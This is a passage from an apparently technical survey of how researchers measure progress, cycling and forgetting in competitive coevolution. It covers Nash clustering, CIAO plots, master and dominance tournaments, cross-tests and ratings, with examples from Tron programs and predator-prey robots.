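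Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many games contain extremely long cycles. Suppose that each player can send the other n bits through legal moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Each strategy can then begin by announcing its identity in code, look up in a shared table who should win, and play to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number), including a single cycle through all of them. In tic-tac-toe n is 5.58, which allows any pattern among 47 strategies. In Go n is at least 1,000, so the game has a cycle at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies long. These strategies sometimes lose on purpose, so nobody trying to win would play them, and the proof does not establish that cycles are common among strategies people play. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not establish the spinning-top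 shape.

Nash clustering finds the Nash equilibrium of a set of strategies, puts every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster, removes those strategies, and repeats. A strategy's cluster number indicates its skill, and the size of the cluster indicates the amount of cycling. In the worked example with c = 1, the clusters are {3}, {2} and {1}. With c = 5, all three strategies fall into one cluster.

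The team applied this method to nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. For most games they used about 1,000 programs that searched to different depths, along with some that tried to lose. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling skill. In a separate analysis of tic-tac-toe that did not rely on sampling, the cycle length guaranteed by their theorem fell rapidly as the players looked further ahead.

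Later studies found a similar shape in games between people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in records from two online chess servers, whether it measured strength by rating or by win rate. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found the most rock-paper-scissors cycles among strategies that won between 40% and 60% of their games.

Part of that bulge may come from the way cycles are counted. Every three-way cycle a strategy belongs to includes one opponent it beats and one that beats it, so the number of its cycles cannot exceed its wins multiplied by its losses. Against 1,000 opponents, a strategy that wins half the time could belong to as many as 250,000 cycles, but one that wins 90% of the time could belong to at most 90,000. Counting cycles therefore favours strategies with middling win rates. The sizes of Nash clusters are better evidence because this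 limit does not apply to them.

The choice of strategies can also distort the clusters. Strategies designed to lose helped reveal the spinning top's narrow bottom. For the video game StarCraft II, Czarnecki and colleagues used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar system. Many had trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents looked as if they had been built to lose. The team says the result describes AlphaStar's strategies more than the game itself.

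Some games have a different shape. In Colonel Blotto, players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice, and the clusters keep growing as skill increases because the strongest players must randomize among more and more arrangements. Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, behaves similarly. In the disc game, which is purely cyclic, learning cycled no matter how many strategies the learners kept. Czarnecki and colleagues respond that theorists designed such games for study rather than enjoyment.

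That answer weakens the case for extending the claim to nature. People keep playing games that reward practice, but no such filter applies to contests between hosts and parasites, some of which resemble matching pennies. The claim also concerns symmetric games, while predators and prey have different strategies. If some natural contest had the spinning-top shape, a lineage might cycle for a long time at middling skill and still make progress once it got past the widest part.

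### Is there a scale without a chosen set of opponents?

Ficici describes a common belief among researchers that coevolution has no objective measure of quality, because an individual's results always depend on its opponents. He argues that the difficulty comes partly from the choice of solution concept, and that an objective measure requires some form of monotonicity.

In his reply, Miconi argues that global superiority is an objective scale whether or not the concept is monotonic. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody can test an individual against every possible opponent, but he argues that people who deny the scale exists are confusing what they cannot measure with what does not exist.

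He is right about that confusion. In the worked example, the average scores of −1, 0 and 1 are properties of the game, even for a population that has met only strategy 1. But he is wrong to claim that the scale would allow an unambiguous comparison of any two individuals under any solution concept. Pareto dominance leaves many pairs unranked, as he acknowledges, and Nash equilibrium separates solutions from non-solutions but does not rank the non-solutions.

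Measuring a population against "all possible opponents" still leaves open which opponents to count and how to weight them. *A-PSRO* (2023), a paper on learning in games, describes the transitive part of a game as the absolute strength of its strategies, but adding a copy of strategy 1 changed those strengths in the worked example. With evolved robots, one might count every setting of the controlling neural network, but many settings may produce the same behaviour. With predators, one would have to decide whether to include animals that no series of mutations could produce. Whether a population has made progress is a matter of fact only after somebody has chosen the opponents, their weights and the rule for comparing scores.

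The choice of test opponent matters less when the cyclic part of the game is small. Balduzzi and colleagues note that in a purely transitive game the same strategy is best against every opponent, so any opponent can be used for the test. This is true of speed in the running model, but not of hosts and parasites with matching types.

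## Ancestral-opponent plots, master tournaments and cross-tests

A simulation can store every champion it produces, so researchers can fill in far more of the payoff matrix than biologists can with frozen bacteria or old pond mud. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, steered by neural networks, for 700 generations. The fitness curves suggested that the populations had stagnated, but such curves can stay flat while both sides improve, so Cliff and Miller also compared champions of different generations.

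### Current individuals against ancestral opponents

Their method was the CIAO plot, short for Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents. After the run, the champion pursuer of each generation competes against the champion evader of its own generation and of every earlier one. Each contest fills one cell of a triangular grid, shaded by how clearly the pursuer won. A second grid does the same for each champion evader against current and earlier pursuers.

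The two imaginary predator populations that always catch 30% of contemporary prey give quite different plots. In one, predators and prey both gain 0.74 units of speed every generation. In the other, both cycle through three tactics. Each cell lists the catch rate in the speed race first and in the cycle second.

| | Prey of generation 1 | Prey of generation 2 | Prey of generation 3 | Prey of generation 4 |
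|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators of generation 1 | 30% / 30% | | | |
| Predators of generation 2 | 50% / 50% | 30% / 30% | | |
| Predators of generation 3 | 70% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 30% / 30% | |
| Predators of generation 4 | 85% / 30% | 70% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 30% / 30% |

A fitness curve would show only the diagonal, which is the same in both histories. The figures differ only for prey from two or more generations earlier. Over many generations, the race produces shading that changes smoothly with distance from the diagonal, while the cycle produces stripes parallel to the diagonal. Cliff and Miller expected these patterns from perfect progress and perfect cycling, respectively.

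The plots can require more contests than the evolution. If each individual meets one opponent per generation, a run of g generations with p individuals on each side takes 2gp contests, while the two triangles together take g². For example, with 700 generations and 100 individuals on each side, evolution takes 140,000 contests and the plots take 490,000.

### Tartan plots

Real plots seldom look like either ideal. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, counted 22 published examples, including some by Cliff and Miller. Eight showed the smooth shading of progress, four were nearly uniform, and ten were irregular, tartan-like patchworks of lines and rectangles. None showed regular stripes. Some researchers had read tartan plots as evidence of cycling.

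A rectangle appears when neither side's champion changes for several generations. Suppose two populations are playing rock-paper-scissors and both champions play rock from generation 50. If one population switches to paper at generation 55 and the other to scissors at generation 60, the plot will contain a block of draws five generations by ten.

Cartlidge and Bullock used this game to find out what produces the patchwork. In their first study, each player's genes were three numbers that set its chances of playing rock, paper and scissors. Two populations of 20 evolved for 256 generations, and every player met every opponent in games of ten bouts. Most mutations changed a player's behaviour only modestly, so each population could follow the other smoothly. A full cycle took about 40 generations. The CIAO plot showed faint, regular stripes, which became obvious after the researchers blurred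 the image and traced the boundaries between its light and dark areas.

In the second study, the players were small programs that chose each move according to the opponent's previous moves. One mutation could transform a program's behaviour, while a slight adjustment might need several. The two populations, now of 25 players each, still cycled, but at an uneven pace. At generation 23, one population's champion was losing with rock against paper, and the population did not evolve scissors until generation 37. This run produced a tartan plot, and the same image processing revealed only one diagonal band, which may have been an artefact of the plot's edge.

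The third study used the same programs and mutations but removed selection, so every player had an equal chance of reproducing. The populations drifted at random, neither responding to the other, and the plot again showed a tartan pattern.

To tell the second and third studies apart, Cartlidge and Bullock marked every generation in which one side's champion mostly played paper or the other side's champion mostly played rock. In the first study, these events alternated at regular intervals. In the second, paper followed every appearance of rock, but on two of eight occasions it appeared without rock before it. In the third, the events came in no particular order. This method requires knowing which events to look for, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors but much harder for robots with many ways of chasing and escaping.

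The researchers reported one representative run of each kind and did not measure how much the tartan plots differed, so a suitable statistic might still separate irregular cycling from drift. The study also does not show that a tartan plot rules out progress, because rock-paper-scissors leaves almost no room for it. A population that improved in occasional jumps would also produce rectangles, though its later champions would keep beating earlier opponents.

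Cartlidge and Bullock expect that cycles will normally be irregular. A population that has to rediscover an old strategy has to wait for the right mutation, and the wait differs each time. It can be especially long if one side beats the other so thoroughly that selection no longer favours any individual over the rest.

They tested a case without such waits by simulating three strains of *Escherichia coli*, one that makes a toxin, one that is sensitive to it, and one that is resistant. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, the resistant strain outgrows the toxic one, and the toxic strain kills the sensitive one. All three survived throughout on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, so each could spread into a neighbourhood without waiting for a mutation. The CIAO plot for one patch of 5 by 5 cells showed fairly regular stripes. A plot for the whole grid would have been uninformative, because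 each strain's total numbers hardly changed. The two-type model of hosts and parasites produces regular loops partly for the same reason, since it assumes that no type ever disappears.

### Master tournaments

Nolfi and Floreano analysed their predator and prey robots with a master tournament. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes this as testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all generations. The results form a square made of the two CIAO triangles joined along the diagonal. The square needs no contests beyond those in the triangles, but it shows each champion's results against both earlier and later opponents.

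In this invented example, C means that the predator catches the prey and a dash means that the prey escapes:

| | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 | Prey 5 | Prey 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 | C | – | – | – | – | – |
| Predator 2 | C | C | – | – | – | – |
| Predator 3 | C | C | – | – | – | – |
| Predator 4 | C | C | – | – | – | – |
| Predator 5 | C | – | – | C | C | C |
| Predator 6 | C | – | – | C | C | C |

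On the diagonal, the predators win twice, lose twice and win twice more. The rest of the grid shows why. Prey 3 escapes every predator, including those that evolved later, so the prey had already evolved a defence against predators 5 and 6 and then lost it. The predators made local progress at generation 5, because predator 5 can catch prey 4, 5 and 6, which no earlier predator could, but they also lost the ability to catch prey 2, which predators 2, 3 and 4 could catch.

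Miconi and Channon found something similar in a run in which simulated creatures built from blocks competed for a cube. One population produced a champion that could beat all the opposing champions they tested, past and future. But another individual got slightly closer to the cube against the current opponent, so it became the next champion. The other population then evolved a creature that could beat the new champion.

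Their run lasted 500 generations, so a full master tournament would have needed 250,000 contests. They instead sampled about every tenth champion, which gave a 50 by 50 grid and a hundredth as many contests. They argue that this coarser sampling loses only short-term detail and can make long-term trends easier to see. This is true of steady trends but not always of cycles. If a population cycled exactly every ten generations, every sample would come from the same stage and the grid would show no change. If the cycle took 11 generations, the grid would appear to show a cycle of 110 generations running backwards.

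Averaging can also hide cycles. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, each master tournament shows the average of ten runs. If the runs were at different stages of a cycle, the average could look smooth even if no single run did.

### Dominance tournaments

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen proposed a method that takes less computation, the dominance tournament. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) applies it to duels between simulated robots that gain energy by eating food. If the two robots collide, the one with more energy wins. In each generation, the champions of the two populations play each other, and the winner becomes the generation champion. The first generation champion is the first dominant strategy. After that, a generation champion becomes dominant only if it beats every previous dominant strategy. Each comparison consists of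 288 games, with 144 food arrangements played from both sides, and the robot that wins more games is superior.

Thirteen runs of 500 generations each produced between 11 and 19 dominant strategies, about 15 on average. A robot one level above another won about 50 more of its 288 games on average, and a robot ten levels above won about 150 more. Even in the run with 19 levels, the method needed at most about 10,000 comparisons, compared with 250,000 for a master tournament.

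The paper also objects that counting victories can mislead. If A defeats 499 of 500 champions and B defeats 498, the count favours A even if B beats A. This is a fair criticism of the totals, but the full grid shows who beat whom. B's win over A also doesn't make B better overall, since A has the higher average score.

In rock-paper-scissors, a dominance tournament would record rock and then paper. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so it never becomes dominant, and the list stops there however long the cycle continues. A list that stops growing could therefore mean cycling, stagnation or even progress. In the earlier game that combines skill with a cycle of size 5, strategy 3 has the best average score but loses to strategy 1, so if a population moved from 1 to 2 to 3, the tournament would not record the last step.

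The method also extends to two populations with different roles, where a new dominant predator must beat all previous dominant prey, and vice versa. If predator 1 is the first dominant strategy in the predator and prey grid, and researchers check the prey before the predators in each later generation, then prey 2, predator 2 and prey 3 would join the list in turn. No later predator would join, because none catches prey 3, even though the predators gained three victims and lost one in generation 5. Prey 4, 5 and 6 would all join because they escape predators 1 and 2, the only predators on the list, although predator 5 catches all three.

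### Comparing whole generations

CIAO plots, master tournaments and dominance tournaments use only champions. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack object that the results depend on how researchers define the best individual, and that researchers can learn little about the rest of a population from its champion. Most researchers choose the individual that does best against the opposing population's previous champion, although some algorithms define success differently.

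Bader-Natal and Pollack instead play every member of each generation against every opponent in every generation, counting 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Let E(C, T) be the average result of one whole generation, C, against an opposing generation, T. They then compare the newest generation with the oldest one still in memory:

performance = (1/n) Σₖ sign[E(C_new, Tₖ) − E(C_old, Tₖ)].

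The sum runs over the n opposing generations in memory, and the sign is 1, 0 or −1. If the newest generation does better than the oldest against eight opposing generations and worse against two, its performance is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The researchers tested the measure on games with a known objective score, and it followed that score closely. They could also distinguish arms races from several kinds of failure, including cycling and disengagement.

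With 700 generations and 100 individuals on each side, this method needs 4.9 billion contests. Keeping only every tenth generation reduces the total to 49 million. Keeping only the most recent 50 generations reduces it to 675 million, but the result depends heavily on the size of the window. If the oldest generation kept is exactly one cycle back, the newest will look no better or worse, and a cycling population will seem unchanging. Using only the sign of each difference also ignores its size, so a trivial gain against most opponents can outweigh a severe loss against a few.

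### Opponents from other runs

None of these methods can establish global progress if all the opponents come from the same run. The opponents in the grid are the ones that shaped the champions, so Miconi and Channon compare such a test to judging a system on the examples it trained on. If all the prey in a run descend from an ancestor that always swerved left, the predators may evolve to cut off left turns. They could beat every prey in the grid and still lose to prey that swerve right.

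Testing champions against future opponents helps a little, because the champions never met them. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* treats good results against future generations as an indication of global progress. But future prey share an ancestor with the prey the champions did meet, and may also swerve left. This is one reason eight CIAO plots could show progress even though Simione and Nolfi found in 2019 that no earlier competitive experiment had shown long-term global progress.

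A cross-test uses opponents from other runs. To compare two groups of N champions, A and B, we give both the same M opponents and average the difference in their scores:

c = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [F(Aᵢ | Oⱼ) − F(Bᵢ | Oⱼ)].

F(Aᵢ | Oⱼ) is the score of champion Aᵢ against opponent Oⱼ, and a positive c means group A did better. The groups can be champions produced by two algorithms, or early and late champions of the same population. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* uses a similar sum to compare algorithms and also reports a pooled test of 40 champion predators against 40 champion prey. Only 40 of these 1,600 pairings matched opponents from the same run.

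Cross-tests can reverse what a single run suggests. Miconi and Channon took the champions of four populations from two runs and counted how many of 150 champions from the other populations each could beat. Two champions with perfect records in their own run beat almost all 150, but others from the same population, also with perfect records, beat far fewer. One population from the second run included champions with perfect records, yet after the first few samples it did worse in the wider test than a population from the first run that had none.

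The top robot from each of Stanley and Miikkulainen's 13 runs also played the ranked dominant strategies of the other 12. Its score against each run was the highest level it could beat, divided by the number of levels in that run. The average score was 91.4%, which shows that the runs reached similar standards. However, a robot that beats level 13 of 15 but loses to level 5 still seems to score 86.7%, so the measure may hide some intransitivity.

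A good average can also hide a specific weakness. One champion predator in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* was effective against most prey, but it spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. The runs in a cross-test also have features in common, such as the arena, the robot's body and the type of neural network. If every run produces predators with the same weakness, and none produces prey that exploit it, the cross-test cannot reveal it.

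### Tron programs against people

An opponent from outside the simulation may find such blind spots. In *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology*, Funes, Sklar and colleagues proposed an experiment with human internet users as one population and computer programs as the other. The two populations played Tron, in which each player leaves a trail and loses by crashing. While waiting for people to play, the system evolved new programs against each other and sent the best ones to the website.

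Researchers can replay a stored program but not a person who played two years ago. Funes (2001) explains in *Evolution of Complexity in Real-World Domains* that keeping a few fixed programs as a yardstick would not have worked well either, because most people would have met them only a few times. The project's first scoring rule gave a program points for doing better than average against each human. Programs that had played longer had met more people and collected more points, so a slightly above-average older program could outrank a new one that had won every game. This rule selected poorly, and the system stopped improving for tens of thousands of games.

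Funes replaced the points with a statistical rating that uses chains of shared opponents. The standard model of this kind is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player i a positive strength πᵢ. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), the probability that i beats j is

p = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

Suppose an early program beats a person 25% of the time and a later program beats the same person 75% of the time. If the person's strength is set to 1, the programs' strengths are 1/3 and 3. The model predicts that the later program would beat the earlier one 90% of the time, though the two have never played each other.

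Measured this way, the Tron system was at first weaker than 70% of the human players, and Funes later rated it among the top 5%. When he used the ratings to choose which programs survived, the system improved again and eventually reached the top 3%. These ratings are relative to the human players, and most of those who kept playing also improved. But new people kept arriving, and Funes found that human performance as a whole stayed about the same, so the rise in rating probably reflects better programs rather than weaker people.

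Using the same rating to select programs and to measure them is risky. The ratings of the best programs formed a flat ceiling, because any program rated above the cutoff kept playing until its rating fell. This lowered ratings that were inflated by luck, but a program that had been unlucky might never play enough games to correct its rating.

Funes also tested whether programs could become good against people by playing only each other. He took ten champions from a 600-generation run without humans, measured them against a fixed set of programs, and then let them play people. The worst champion won 10% of its games against the fixed set and ranked below almost every other rated program against people. Among the other nine, results against the fixed set did not predict results against people (the correlation is about −0.05). The champion that won 96.7% of its games against the fixed set did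 better against people than 77% of rated programs, while the one that won 46.7% did better than 81%. Later champions were no better than earlier ones on either measure, and Funes concluded that after about 100 generations the population was changing without improving.

Some of the programs trained by self-play were good against people, and Funes thought that skill against programs and skill against people were related. But testing against one kind of opponent identified only the very worst player against the other kind. People are also an incomplete test, because they use only some of the possible strategies.

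### What a rating hides

A rating assumes that superiority is transitive. If rock, paper and scissors play each other equally often, all three get the same rating, and the model predicts that each will win half its games against each of the others, although every result is certain. In the game that combines skill with a cycle of size 5, a population's rating would fall if it switched from strategy 3 back to strategy 1, even though 1 beats 3.

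Elo ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) found that most of the real games studied departed significantly from the model's assumptions, including the assumption that players' strengths do not change. The assumption of constant strength matters especially in coevolution, where researchers want to measure how strength changes. They can reduce the problem by treating each generation's champion as a separate player, but they then need enough games to rate each one.

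*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) points out that Elo ratings can also place a player who beats everybody below one who does not. Suppose that A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, A wins 51% of its games and B wins 74%, mostly because of its results against C. B therefore gets the highest rating, although A is the favourite against both opponents. Average scores caused a similar problem in a contest for programs playing Ms Pac-Man. According to *Predicting Dominance Rankings for Score-based Games*, a program could rank high by playing extremely well against a few opponents and only moderately well against the rest.

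*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which scores players against the Nash equilibrium mixture instead of against every opponent equally. Under this rule, humans tied with the best AI agents of the time. In the game with a cycle of size 5, all three strategies score 0 because each breaks even against the equilibrium. Equal scores describe how the strategies compare more fairly than a ranking would, but they hide the cycle, and only the table of results shows which strategy beats which.

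The table compares the methods for a run of g generations with p individuals on each side. It gives the number of contests each method requires beyond those needed for evolution.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness curve | Which side is winning now | Whether either side is improving | None |
| CIAO plots | Gains and losses against past opponents; regular cycling | The difference between irregular cycling and drift; weakness against strangers | About g² for both sides |
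| Master tournament | The same, plus abandoned champions that would have beaten later opponents | Weakness against opponents from outside the run | About g² |
| Coarse-grained master tournament, sampling every jth generation | Long-term trends | Short cycles, which can look like long ones or like no change | About (g/j)² |
| Dominance tournament | A series of champions that each beat all previous dominant ones | Gains in average score that involve a loss to an old champion; why the series stopped | At most g comparisons for each dominant strategy, with many games in each |
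| Whole-generation comparison | The direction of change in whole populations, and failures that champions can hide | The size of gains and losses; cycles that match the memory window | g²p², or less with a limited memory |
| Cross-test | Improvement against opponents from other runs | Weaknesses that all runs share; single bad matchups, if only the average is reported | Additional runs, plus one contest per pairing |
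| Rating against people | Improvement against opponents from outside the simulation | Intransitivity; changes in the people | Many human games, more than 300,000 in the Tron project |

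## Cycling and forgetting in coevolutionary algorithms

Champions of evolved populations often lose to opponents that their ancestors could beat. When this happens, at least one of two assumptions behind the argument for progress has failed. The first is that superiority is transitive. If it is not, a series of improvements can lead back to the start, and the population may cycle. The second is that a population keeps the abilities that beat its earlier opponents. If it loses them, it has forgotten. Cycling and forgetting can both occur while every generation does well against its current opponents, which is all the usual algorithm measures.

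### A plain two-population algorithm

Most competitive experiments use some version of this procedure:

1. Create two populations of random candidates, such as settings for the neural networks that steer predators and prey.
2. Choose a few opponents for each candidate from the other population.
3. Run the contests and average each candidate's results to get its instantaneous fitness.
4. Keep the candidates with the highest fitness in each population and discard the rest.
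5. Fill the next generation with mutated copies of the survivors.
6. Return to step 2 with the new generation, and stop after a fixed number of generations.

No step compares a candidate with its grandparents, or tests it against the opponents they faced.

Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, describes a version in which each candidate x meets its own random sample of μ opponents. Its fitness is the share of them that it beats:

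f(x) = (1/μ) Σᵢ score(x, sᵢ),

where the score is 1 if x beats opponent sᵢ and 0 otherwise. In the simplest test case, candidates are numbers and the higher number wins. The number itself is then an absolute measure of quality, but selection depends only on wins and losses. A candidate with the number 40 that happens to meet 10, 20 and 30 scores 1, while a candidate with the number 60 that meets 50, 70 and 80 scores only 1/3. Small samples can therefore favour the worse candidate even when the game is perfectly transitive.

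Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, introduced several number games like this one to study coevolution in its simplest form. According to Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, they evolved two populations of 25 individuals, whose numbers could range from 0 to 100. Each individual met 15 opponents, which was enough for both populations to reach the maximum.

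### A numbers game with a circle in it

In Watson and Pollack's intransitive game, each player is a list of numbers instead of a single one. Two players compare only the dimension on which they are closest, and the player with the higher number there wins. (Their other versions concern different failures.) With two numbers per player, three players can form a circle:

| Contest | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Numbers compared | Winner |
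|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) against (4, 5) | 3 | 1 | 6 and 5 | (1, 6) |
| (4, 5) against (2, 4) | 2 | 1 | 5 and 4 | (4, 5) |
| (2, 4) against (1, 6) | 1 | 2 | 2 and 1 | (2, 4) |

A population could move from (2, 4) to (4, 5), then to (1, 6), and then back to (2, 4), beating its predecessor at every step. Only the move to (4, 5) raises both numbers. The move to (1, 6) lowers the first number by three and raises the second by one, and the move back to (2, 4) lowers the second by two and raises the first by one.

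Unlike rock-paper-scissors, this game leaves room for improvement. A player whose numbers are both higher than its opponent's wins on either dimension, so (5, 7) beats all three players in the circle. The total of a player's numbers can therefore serve as an external measure of quality. This total goes from 6 to 9 to 7 and back to 6 around the circle. Watson and Pollack distinguish this kind of external measure from perceived performance, which is how well a player does against the opponents it meets.

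The populations oscillated. Noble describes a ten-dimensional version in which the best possible player scores 10 on each dimension, and reports that coevolution could even lower objective fitness. He adds that this was not genetic drift. Selection itself was lowering objective fitness, because the players that won were often worse by the external measure.

### When intransitivity does and does not cause cycling

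A population need not cycle even when the payoff matrix contains a cycle. Funes and Pujals proved this in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution* for a much simpler algorithm with a single player. At each step, the algorithm makes a mutated copy of the player and replaces the original if the copy wins a contest between them. In the two-number game, a player is a point on a plane, and a mutation moves it a random distance of up to 1 in a random direction.

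Half of all mutants beat the original. A quarter of all mutants raise both numbers. Another quarter raise one number slightly and lower the other by more, and they win because the two players compare the number that has changed least. Half of the replacements therefore reduce the total. But the gains are larger than the losses, and if mutations are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, the average replacement raises each number by

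(2 − √2)/3 ÷ (π/2) ≈ 0.12.

After 100 replacements, each number has risen by about 12 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of replacements, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the chance that an ancestor beats its distant descendant approaches zero. The population makes steady progress even though superiority is intransitive in this game.

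Funes and Pujals generalise this result to games where the same pattern of winning and losing directions surrounds every point. The outcome depends on the average of all winning steps. If that average step leads to a point that beats the starting point, the population improves steadily, as in the numbers game. If the winning directions balance exactly, the average is zero and the population wanders at random. It keeps returning close to its old positions, and early players beat later ones however long the run continues. Funes and Pujals note that a game chosen at random would have this exact balance with probability zero.

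A series of winning steps can also lead, on average, to a point that loses to the starting point. In a game where the winning directions are mostly north-east and north-west, but a step due north loses, the sideways movements cancel out and the population travels north. Each new player beats the one it replaces, but later players almost always lose to their distant ancestors.

Larger populations help with this kind of deception. If the algorithm makes many mutants and keeps the winner of a tournament among them, the population follows the largest group of winning directions instead of the average of all of them. In a perfectly balanced game, the population still wanders. Accepting only mutants that beat each of the last several players doesn't prevent this either. Funes and Pujals only sketch the proofs for larger populations, and their full proofs cover games with three winning directions.

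The steady progress in the numbers game also depends on the numbers having no upper limit. Suppose neither number can exceed 10. The player (10, 10) then cannot lose, but a population that gets close to it tends to move away again. At (9.9, 9.9), a mutant can raise both numbers only by landing in a square with sides of 0.1. By area, about 19 times as many mutants win by gaining a few hundredths of a point on one number while losing about half a point on the other. Funes and Pujals prove that the population never settles at the best point, although it would in a transitive game. They suggest that smaller mutations near the limit might solve the problem.

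Watson and Pollack's numbers had an upper limit, which may partly explain why their populations oscillated while those of Funes and Pujals improved. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of populations. Animals and robots have physical limits too, so Watson and Pollack's bounded game is probably the better guide to them.

### Forgetting without a circle

Populations can forget even when strategies do not beat one another in a circle. *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (Williams, 2004) gives a simple example. One population can solve problem A but not problem B, so the other population concentrates on B. If the first population forgets how to solve A while it learns to solve B, the second population returns to A. The two populations go back and forth even though the first could in principle learn to solve both problems.

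Take an invented contest between burglars, who come in by the door or the window, and guards, who watch one or both. The table shows how often a guard stops the burglar:

| | Burglars use the door | Burglars use the window |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches the door | 100% | 0% |
| Guard watches the window | 0% | 100% |
| Guard watches both | 100% | 100% |

Without the last row, this is a matching game like the one between hosts and parasites. A guard can watch the window only by neglecting the door, so guards and burglars can cycle even if mutation never damages a useful ability. With the last row, the guards' best strategy is to watch both, and nothing in the game forces them to give it up. But when every burglar uses the window, guards that watch both do no better than guards that watch only the window, so selection no longer removes guards that have lost the ability to watch the door.

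Mutation can then destroy the ability quickly. Suppose watching the door depends on ten bits in a guard's genome, and each bit has a 2% chance of flipping when the guard reproduces. If we ignore the rare mutations that repair the damage, 0.98¹⁰ or about 82% of guards still have the ability after one generation. After ten generations 13% have it, and after fifty about one in 25,000. If burglars return to the door after ten generations, the guards that still have the ability will spread, but if they return after fifty, a population of 100 will almost certainly have to evolve it again.

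Guards may also lose the ability through selection. If watching the door lowers a guard's score by 10%, and guards reproduce in proportion to their scores, the share of guards that watch both falls from 90% to 10% in about 42 generations, even without mutation. Resistance disappears in the same way in the gene-for-gene model when it lowers fitness.

A population can forget even when all strategies lie on a single scale. Suppose two populations play a game in which the higher number wins. The blue population averages 60, and the red population has fallen from an average of 55 to 30. A blue player with 40 now wins as often as one with 60. If most mutations lower a high number, as random changes to a working design often do, the blue average will slide towards 40, and the old red players could then beat the blue ones. As long as the red players keep improving, however, the blue players have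 to keep their numbers high to win, and any that beat the current red players could also beat the earlier ones. In a fully transitive game, forgetting is therefore possible only if the opponents get weaker or the contests stop testing ability.

Researchers can distinguish forgetting from cycling that is unavoidable in the game by looking for a single strategy that beats both the old and the new opponents. If such a strategy exists and the population once had it but lost it, the population has forgotten. The prey in the invented master tournament forgot in this way when they replaced a champion that escaped every predator. If no such strategy exists, any individual that beats the new opponents will lose to some old one. Such a strategy is easy to find in a table of three rows but difficult to find among neural networks, where a failed search may only mean that the researchers did not look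 hard enough.

Cycling can itself cause forgetting. Shi, Xie and Li (2025) write in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* that a strong strategy may score badly if it is assessed at an unfavourable point in the cycle, and selection may then discard it. They also note that intransitivity can sometimes help by keeping several strategies in the population at once.

Forgetting is not inevitable. Williams evolved equations to match a target function, and their opponents were points where the equations had to be accurate. Coevolution produced an acceptable equation in 78% of runs, while ordinary evolution never did. But the opponents came from a fixed grid of only 676 points, and one equation can be accurate at all of them.

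### Robot predators and prey

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved two populations of 100 simulated Kheperas, which are small wheeled robots, for 100 generations. The arena was a square 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera with a narrow field of view. The prey could move twice as fast but had only short-range sensors, which could not detect a predator approaching from behind on the left or right.

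Each robot competed in ten contests against the champions of the ten previous generations. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within the time limit and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. The best 20 robots in each population produced five offspring each, with a 2% chance of changing each bit of the genome. Nolfi and Floreano repeated the experiment ten times and compared the champions in master tournaments.

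In the best run, both sides improved for a while and then their performance dropped suddenly. Average performance over all ten runs did not rise, partly because the rises and drops came at different times in different runs. Champions from late generations did not reliably beat opponents from much earlier ones.

Nolfi and Floreano watched the robots to find out why. Predators switched between chasing the prey and staying in roughly the same place until the prey came close. Prey switched between waiting near a wall and moving fast around the arena. The table shows which side had the advantage:

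| | Prey wait by a wall | Prey keep moving |
|---|---|---|
| Predators chase | Predators | Prey |
| Predators wait for a chance to attack | Prey | Predators |

This is again a matching game, so every switch by one side gives the other a reason to switch.

In the best run, the prey adopted constant movement in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and adopted it again in generations 58 and 98. The predators adopted the waiting strategy in generation 10, abandoned it 28 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 57. These dates do not fit the simple cycle exactly, because both times the predators began to wait before the prey began to move, although waiting is the counter to constant movement. Nolfi and Floreano point out that each strategy was a class of similar behaviours, that results depended partly on chance, and that a population could contain several strategies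 at once.

The robots were forgetting as well as cycling. A change of strategy made most of the previous refinements useless, and the population lost them and had to rediscover them when it returned to the old strategy. Cycling through the same four combinations could still have produced progress if each return had started from a better version, but the flat average suggests that this usually did not happen.

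One type of prey came close to escaping the cycle. It moved in circles while it waited and fled once it detected a predator, which could in principle work against both kinds of predator, but its sensors often detected the predator too late. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a wide field of view, the performance of both populations rose significantly over the generations, even when averaged over all ten runs. The cycling therefore depended partly on the prey's body, which had prevented it from refining this strategy.

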